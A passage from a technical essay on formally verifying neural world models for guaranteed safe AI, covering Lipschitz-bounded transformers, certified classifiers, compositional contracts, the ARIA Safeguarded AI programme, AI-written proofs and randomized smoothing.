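An error that looks small can thus use up much of a proof's margin. The score adds up the differences in all variables, so the verifier has to allow for the whole 0.093 being error in the pole's angle. If the angle is in radians, that is 5.3 degrees, almost half of the 12-degree tilt that the later version's specification allows. The generator's bound of 1.472 would be 84 degrees, which would rule out every proof.

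Scoring whole runs helps keep the proved range narrower than the recursion does, because the score already includes errors that compound from step to step, so the verifier never feeds them back into the next step. But the score holds only for one controller and one length of run.

The guarantee also holds only on average over starting states. With 100 equally likely starting cells, every run from five of them could break the bound even though the verifier certified all five. Bad cases do cluster, as violations did in the trajectory network of Mathiesen and colleagues. A tighter guarantee needs far more data. Claiming a failure rate below one in a million takes at least 999,999 runs of the real system.

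### When the environment really is random

The three toy systems suit a model without latents because position and angle determine the whole image. The braking test, which uses scenes from a driving simulator, is more realistic. In that test, the deterministic model's simulated runs were only slightly closer to the real ones than the generator's were (4.45% of the state range against 5.26%).

Suppose a low sun makes a car's controller overestimate every distance by 3 metres, and braking is safe as long as the error is less than 2 metres. A deterministic model trained on sunny and overcast frames with a squared-error loss generates something like their average. If the controller overestimates distance by only 1.5 metres on that average image, the safety proof succeeds, but a car driving into the sun still crashes. A conformal bound might not reveal the problem either, because if 3% of drives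 are into a low sun, a 95% bound can hold overall while failing on all of them.

The randomness can instead come from outside the network. In the drone model, the program samples the gust and the network is deterministic, so the proof covers a precisely known set of gusts. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does something similar for images. Its network generates a colour image of the road from the state and one latent with a physical meaning, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof covers a stated set of conditions.

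They also chose every layer to make verification easier. The sun's height only rescales and shifts whole channels near the end of the network, so it changes the scene's appearance but not its geometry. The network multiplies two varying quantities only in this rescaling step. They use a kind of normalization that becomes multiplication by fixed numbers once training ends.

The network has 29,000 parameters, against 3.9 million for the earlier colour generator, and it drew held-out frames more accurately, although the earlier generator was trained on a different dataset. The network's typical error was still about 30 levels out of 255 per colour value, and there is no proof of how closely its frames match the simulated camera's, let alone a real camera's.

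The next table shows results on the braking problem that Cai and colleagues had split into 10,000 cells.

| Camera model | Verification by | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey generator, four latents | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey generator, four latents | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model, height of the sun | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

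Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell with the same generator that Cai and colleagues used, so latents don't rule out verification. Of the 3,867 extra cells they proved safe, 2,208 came from analysing forward one step at a time. Another 1,105 came from working backwards from the collision states, and nearly all the rest came from tuning the relaxations and splitting the cells further. For the colour model, nearly all the undecided cells are ones they hadn't analysed yet, and they expect the full problem to take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 days on one GPU.

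The proofs are also more conservative than necessary, because the verifier allows the sun a different height in every frame, 20 times a second. Making the height a state variable that never changes would remove these impossible cases, but it would add a dimension for the verifier to split.

The colour results depend on a restriction in the controller. The original controller read distances with an attention network, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with a convolutional one. In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional reader and 10 with an attention reader of the original size. But the convolutional reader's average error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the attention reader.

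### Restricting how a model compresses its state

When a system has too many state variables to split, a designer can train an *encoder*, a network that compresses the state into a few numbers. The verifier covers the compressed space with cells, finds which cells the system can move to from each one, and checks the specification on the resulting graph. This is sound only if the verifier has the locations of the obstacles and the goal in the compressed space. An unrestricted encoder can fold the space, so that a point deep inside an obstacle lands on the outer edge of the obstacle's compressed image. Sampling the obstacle's surface would miss that point.

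In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) prevent this by restricting the encoder to convex functions with strictly increasing activations and full-rank weight matrices. The edge of an encoded obstacle then always comes from the obstacle's surface. They encode many sample points, take the smallest convex shape around the results and widen it by a calculated margin. The widened shape contains the whole encoded obstacle with at least 99.99% confidence.

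Several states can be compressed to the same point and then move apart, so the compressed model predicts a set of next points. Reed and colleagues learn these sets with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives an error bound with each prediction. The bound relies on an assumed limit on how irregular the true motion is, much like the Lipschitz constant that must be assumed for an unknown force.

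Their largest test was a robot that steers around obstacles using 24 distance readings. Adding its position gives 26 variables, and dividing each into ten pieces would give 10²⁶ cells. With the variables compressed to two numbers, the problem took less than two hours, and the proof covered 48% of the compressed space. In one undecided cell near an obstacle, one run was safe and another was not, so no proof could cover the whole cell.

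The example suits the approach because, in a room with fixed obstacles, the robot's position determines all 24 readings. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a convex encoder limits what the compressed space can represent, and they leave open how to handle random disturbances.

### World models written entirely as code

A language model can write the whole world model as a program, with no network in it. It reads recorded data, proposes rules for the next state, tests them on transitions it hasn't seen and revises them where they fail. The language model can be large and opaque, because the verifier only has to analyse the program. People can also read the program, which helps with the auditing that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for.

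Written equations can save a lot of work. Certifying a compressed network for the Lorenz system took 89 hours, but the system's equations fit on three lines, with three constants and two products of variables. A language model that recognized the form of these equations from data would only have to fit the constants.

But code doesn't remove the other sources of error. In the wrapping example, the boxes around the rotating square grow even though no network is involved. A program can fit all the recorded data and still fail outside it, for instance if it uses the steady-airflow formula for a drone that descends quickly. Its model error therefore needs measuring, like a network's. Some things, such as camera images or economies, may have no short description. For those, the program can still supply the structure, and a network can learn the difference between the program's predictions and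 the data.

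## Whether the trade-off can hold as models grow

Handwritten equations can model the parts of an environment that people understand, but a richer environment leaves more for the network to learn. A restricted network then makes larger errors, while an unrestricted one takes longer to certify. Restriction stays worthwhile only if the certification time for unrestricted networks grows faster than the errors of restricted ones.

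In the one-step proof on the set [−1, 1], for example, the restricted network had an error of 0.05 and needed 8 pieces per variable, while the large network needed 13. If the environment becomes harder and only the restricted network's error grows, that network loses its advantage at an error of 0.068, where it also needs 13 pieces. At 0.1, which is the whole margin at each edge, its proof fails.

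The restricted network's advantage grows with the number of variables. With 20 variables, the large network needs about 16,000 times as many pieces. But even the restricted network needs 8²⁰ pieces, or about 10¹⁸, and a verifier checking ten million pieces a second would take more than 3,600 years. In an environment with many variables, a restriction is therefore useful only if it lets the verifier avoid splitting the region at all. A Lipschitz bound can do that, and researchers have tried it on networks of up to two billion parameters.

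### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

Brau and colleagues point out that every standard type of layer except attention has a Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies varying quantities, and the slope of a product grows with those quantities. The function x², for example, has slope 2x, so no constant bounds its slope for every x.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers whose bound stays below a limit set in advance. They made three main changes:

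- They divided the attention scores by a larger number than usual, which keeps the slope of attention at or below 1 as long as its inputs have at most unit size.
- An ordinary transformer layer adds its result to its input, which can double the bound at every layer. With N layers, they instead took (N − 1)/N of the input plus 1/N of the result.
- After every training step, they capped the norms of the weight matrices.

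The restriction did not hurt performance on a small problem. A transformer with about two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger unrestricted transformer, although Newhouse and colleagues say the larger one may not have been carefully tuned.

They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

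| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard design) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

The model with a bound of 10 lost nearly half the accuracy. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to guessing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the unrestricted model. The restricted model that matched the standard one needed four times as much text, and its bound is useless for a proof because a growth factor of 10²⁶⁴ would allow the rounding error in a single input to change the output by practically any amount.

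The bound gets this large because it multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all the layers. A block with two weight matrices of norm 16 can have a Lipschitz constant of about 227. In a stack of 24 blocks, taking a weighted average of each block's input and output, with a weight of 1/24 on the output, reduces the constant to about 10.4 per block, but 10.4²⁴ is still about 10²⁴. Attention makes the bound much larger, because its slope depends on how large the values inside the network can get, and the bound on those values also grows from layer to layer.

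The true constant is probably far smaller than the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 inside the standard model. So the table reflects both how loose the bound is and how much limiting the slope hurts. Newhouse and colleagues report no large model with a bound between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, where a useful compromise would have to be.

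Text may be an unusually bad case, because a single word such as "not" can change what should come next, whereas physical quantities usually change more gradually. Still, the same method lost no accuracy on Shakespeare but nearly half on internet text, and a sceptic would predict a change in that direction.

### Certified image models with billions of parameters

Image classifiers have scaled better. Hu and colleagues built their network without attention, using only operations that, like orthogonal matrices, preserve distances exactly.

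Preserving all distances rules out most ways of combining neighbouring pixels. Averaging two neighbours, for instance, turns both (1, −1) and (0, 0) into 0, so two different images become identical. Hu and colleagues proved that if a convolution works on one channel at a time and preserves all distances, it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

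One test of how performance changes with model size used 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The certificates cover any change of total size 1 to an image, such as one colour value going from its minimum to its maximum.

| Parameters | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
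| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling added about 2.8 points of accuracy and 1.8 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 left certified accuracy flat.

At this distance, doubling the network from one billion to two billion parameters raised accuracy on all 1,000 categories from 40.2% to 41.0% and certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4%. At the smaller distance of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter network reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. Ordinary classifiers trained on extra images passed 90% accuracy on the same test in 2021, so the restricted networks are still far behind.

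Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the largest distance from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and adding artificially generated images fixed it. Training time is no longer much of an obstacle. On eight graphics processors, the two-billion-parameter network took 17.8 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier certified network with 86 million parameters.

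If a network like this predicted the next state, its certified growth factor would be 1 at any size, and the proved range would widen only by the model error at each step. That is the best evidence that restriction can scale. But Hu and colleagues trained only classifiers, which can ignore most of an image, while a world model has to predict the next state. It is not known whether a distance-preserving network could do that accurately.

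### How far verification is behind learned simulators

Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates playable two-dimensional worlds, had 11 billion parameters in early 2024. NVIDIA's Cosmos models, which generate video for training robots and self-driving cars, had up to 14 billion in January 2025. The next table lists large networks with at least one proven property, including several from earlier sections.

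| What the proof covers | Parameters | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Label of one image under small changes, from a Lipschitz bound | 2 billion | 2026 |
| Label of one image under very small changes, from a verifier | 138 million | 2026 |
| Output of an image generator with five inputs, over small boxes | 68 million | 2026 |
| Gap between two models of the Lorenz system, over a whole region | 4.2 million | 2025 |
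| Safety of a braking car, with a colour camera model | 29,000 | 2026 |
| Steady approach of a quadrotor to its target, with learned physics | 275 | 2026 |

Genie is about five times as large as the network in the first row, but 380,000 times as large as the camera model and 40 million times as large as the quadrotor networks. The last two rows are the closest to what a safety proof needs, because they cover a whole region of states and a system that acts on what it sees, while the first two cover a single picture at a time.

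Parameter counts also understate the difference. Some of the Cosmos models are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and run the network dozens of times to turn it into a video. A verifier would have to bound dozens of copies of the network in a row to cover one prediction, and more to cover later ones. These models' attention layers also contain the products that made the transformers' bounds explode.

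The gap could matter less than it seems, because these simulators predict everything visible, including the texture of the road, while a safety proof may need only a few quantities. This is the main argument that small networks could be enough.

### Building a large model from small components

A proof can need very little detail. To prove that the drone lands at no more than 0.5 m/s, it is enough to know that the ground effect never pushes it down, so no network is needed. If the limit were 0.4 m/s, someone would have to model the ground effect, because the proof would need it to provide at least half a newton of lift whenever the gust blows hardest downward. A coarse model is easy to verify, but it rules out actions that a better model would show to be safe.

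If an environment has many parts, an engineer could model each with its own small network and prove a contract for each, such as "if the inflow stays in this range, the level stays in that one". Together, the contracts must imply that the whole system is safe. Chip designers already work this way. In 2023, engineers used a proof split into cases to show that a circuit for dividing double-precision numbers is correct, and the proof took 7.5 hours to run. Designers still rely largely on simulation to check a whole complex chip, though.

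Contracts lose information wherever two components interact. Suppose two connected tanks always hold between 9.9 and 10.1 litres in total, and the contract for each tank guarantees between 3 and 7 litres. Adding the two ranges gives a total between 6 and 14 litres, because the contracts omit the fact that one tank fills as the other drains. The engineer can fix this by adding an equation for the conservation of water across both tanks. In a large model, someone has to find every such relationship that the proof depends on.

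Errors can also feed back. Let the error in component A's output be at most a + p times the error in B's, and the error in B's at most b + q times the error in A's. Substituting one into the other gives

error in A ≤ (a + p·b) / (1 − p·q),

as long as p·q is below 1. With a = b = 0.1, p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the error in A is at most 0.25. With p = q = 0.9 it is at most 1. When p·q reaches 1, the contracts no longer give any bound, even though each component's own error is still only 0.1. In a one-way chain the factors multiply instead, so a hundred components with a growth factor of 1.1 each would widen a range almost 14,000 times.

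Verifying a model part by part works well when the parts influence each other weakly or when the whole has a helpful structure. The freeway with 1,000 sections that Alavi and colleagues certified is monotone, so a single order on the states covers every interface between sections. An economy or a city, by contrast, has strong feedback and no obvious order.

Better verifiers are another reason for optimism, but they help unrestricted networks at least as much. If a new method halved the looseness of both networks in the six-variable example, the large network would need 117,649 pieces instead of 4.8 million. The restricted one would still need fewer, but both proofs would take little compute, and the large network's accuracy would matter more than the compute saved. Progress in verification therefore lets engineers verify larger networks and weakens the case for restricting the architecture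 on problems they can already handle.

### Open environments

Critics of the guaranteed safe AI approach doubt that anyone can model the environments that matter most. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof. Anthropic researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does.

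This objection applies to large networks as well as small ones, since no architecture can learn what isn't in the data. But it is more serious for restricted networks, because every restriction depends on knowledge of the system being modeled. When that system is poorly understood, the designer can't tell which inputs are safe to leave out or what Lipschitz constant the real process has.

Supporters reply that a model can be safe without being detailed. A gatekeeper that can't predict a new molecule's effects can still block an AI from making it. Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement that a world model overapproximate the possible outcomes allows this. But such blocking makes the AI less useful, and Hatfield-Dodds also objects on that ground. He supports using AI to write verified tools and software, but thinks that doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

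In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This is also an argument against restricting networks to piecewise-linear, monotone or Lipschitz-bounded architectures, which all build in human knowledge about what the answer should look like.

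The record Sutton cites is about average performance, while a safety proof needs a bound on the worst case. The billion-parameter classifiers also combine a strict restriction with the scaling he recommends. Still, his argument suggests that restrictions that let networks grow, such as orthogonal matrices, will last longer than ones that limit a network to a few dozen units.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

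The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested some of these hopes with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, launched by Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its original aim, set out in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper.

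In late 2025 the programme cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that the selection would probably have ended without a successful team.

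Ammann then took over as director and wrote in May 2026 that £18 million had moved from that strand to the mathematical tools, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and made cybersecurity its first priority. According to Ammann's programme page, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Existing physical projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry to build its models.

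The programme's first demonstrations will now concern software, where the verifier can work from the code itself. The stated reasons for this change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and the change does not show that verified models of physical systems fail. But it delays an answer to the harder question of whether such models can include large neural components.

In the new thesis, Ammann is also cautious about neural networks, writing that it may not be tractable to prove directly that one keeps a power grid stable. She prefers *neural certificates*, such as the barrier certificates described earlier, because an AI can do the hard search for one and a small trusted program can check it. This helps when the dynamics are written as equations, but if they are themselves a large network, the checker has to bound that network together with the certificate over the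 whole region, which brings back the original problem. In climate modeling, epidemiology and similar sciences, she suggests the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs, which a small program can check line by line. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models particularly well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again, so nobody has to trust the model.

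The largest demonstration so far, from October 2026, is described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The method started with *fuzz tests*, which throw random inputs at a program to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software turned each test into a formal statement that no input causes a crash, and Claude then proved it. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests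 had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they hold for a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. Proving that a program doesn't crash is also much easier than proving that it does the right thing.

A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on the x86 processors that most servers use. Frontier models wrote the proof under expert guidance. Because it covers the compiled program, it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

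These results directly help the coded part of a hybrid world model. Code consists of loops, branches and named quantities, and a proof can follow the same structure. An AI can suggest a loop invariant and prove it once, and that proof covers any number of repetitions. For the drone, it could prove that the program adds the forces correctly, that the floor-contact branch covers every case, and that the landing is safe for any ground effect in an allowed range.

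The code that runs a neural network is easy to verify. It is a short loop that multiplies numbers from a table, and the proof that it never reads outside the table is nearly the same for 275 parameters as for 11 billion. What the network computes is harder to verify because it depends on the numbers in the table, which has no branches or named quantities for a proof to follow. Proving that the output stays in a range usually requires going through cases, as branch and bound does.

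A better prover can't always keep proofs short as networks grow. Proving that a network never breaks a rule is a coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that such problems include true statements with no short proof of any kind. Networks like that may be rare among trained ones, but even a very capable AI couldn't find short proofs for them. Restricting the architecture, or training with proved bounds, is a way to choose networks that do have short proofs.

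AI provers can still help with neural components in other ways. They could prove that a verifier's code is sound, which would address the wrong answers verifiers still give in competitions. Proofs about compiled code could also cover the order in which a particular machine adds numbers, which verifiers based on real arithmetic ignore. AI systems can also write better verifiers, as Vibecheck's developers found, and they can replace some networks with equations.

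### Correct proofs about the wrong model

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to stating correctly what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its definitions, not that the definitions match the real system.

In one example, an AI had to formalize a deliberately wrong step, that 3ˣ = 5 implies 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and implies anything, including the wrong answer. The planners described earlier have the same fault when they take each unit's range from sampled data, because the constraints then silently exclude dangerous states.

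In another case, researchers asked Claude to model a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with that program. Such descriptions by leading AI models scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

When the system being modeled is software, a tool can translate the code into a formal model by fixed rules, or run both on the same inputs and compare the results. A physical environment has no source code to translate, and a world model of it can be compared with measurements only at the states where someone has taken them. Establishing model error therefore remains as hard as before, and it will make up a larger share of the work as the rest gets easier.

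### Statistical guarantees for a large network

Engineers can run a large network many times and draw a statistical conclusion instead of proving a bound. Larger networks take more computation per run but don't need more runs, so the method works for a simulator with billions of parameters. Conformal prediction, which Geng and colleagues used for their camera model, is one such method.

A conclusion drawn from samples holds only for the distribution they came from. An AI that plans with a world model chooses its own actions, so it can leave that distribution, and the planners described earlier tended to pick actions for which the model was wrong. A proved bound doesn't have this problem within its region, because it covers every input there.

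*Randomized smoothing* can guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input near a given point. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the most common answer can't change if it won by a large enough margin. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, the answer stays the same for changes of size up to σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

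For σ = 0.5 and a confidence of 99.9%, the best case, in which every noisy copy gets the same answer, gives these distances:

| Noisy copies | Proved lower limit on p | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Hu and colleagues raise two objections to randomized smoothing. Its certificates have a small chance of being false, which they consider unacceptable where security depends on them. It also needs thousands of runs per image, which takes so much computation that most studies test at most 1,000 images. The first objection is less serious than it looks, because if the network gives the same answer for every noisy copy of an image, cutting the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in fifty million takes only about 2.6 times as many copies. The second objection holds, since a network with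 a built-in Lipschitz bound needs only one run per image.

The idea also works for a component that predicts a number. If the ground-effect network's output is clipped to between 0 and 1 newton and averaged over normally distributed errors in the height with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the average can never change faster than 0.4/0.1 = 4 newtons per metre. The worst case is a network that jumps from 0 to 1, which averaging smooths into a cumulative normal curve with that maximum slope. The averaged network therefore has a known Lipschitz constant without any analysis of its weights, even if it has 11 billion parameters. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of the average is within 0.02 newtons of the true average with 99.9% confidence.

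Smoothing reduces accuracy much as a built-in bound does. Where the real force jumps by 1 newton, the averaged prediction is off by more than 0.1 newtons across a strip about 0.26 metres wide. For a network designed with a bound of 4, the strip is at least 0.2 metres wide. The large network can be any size and design, but its extra accuracy is lost wherever the real force changes faster than the averaged prediction can.
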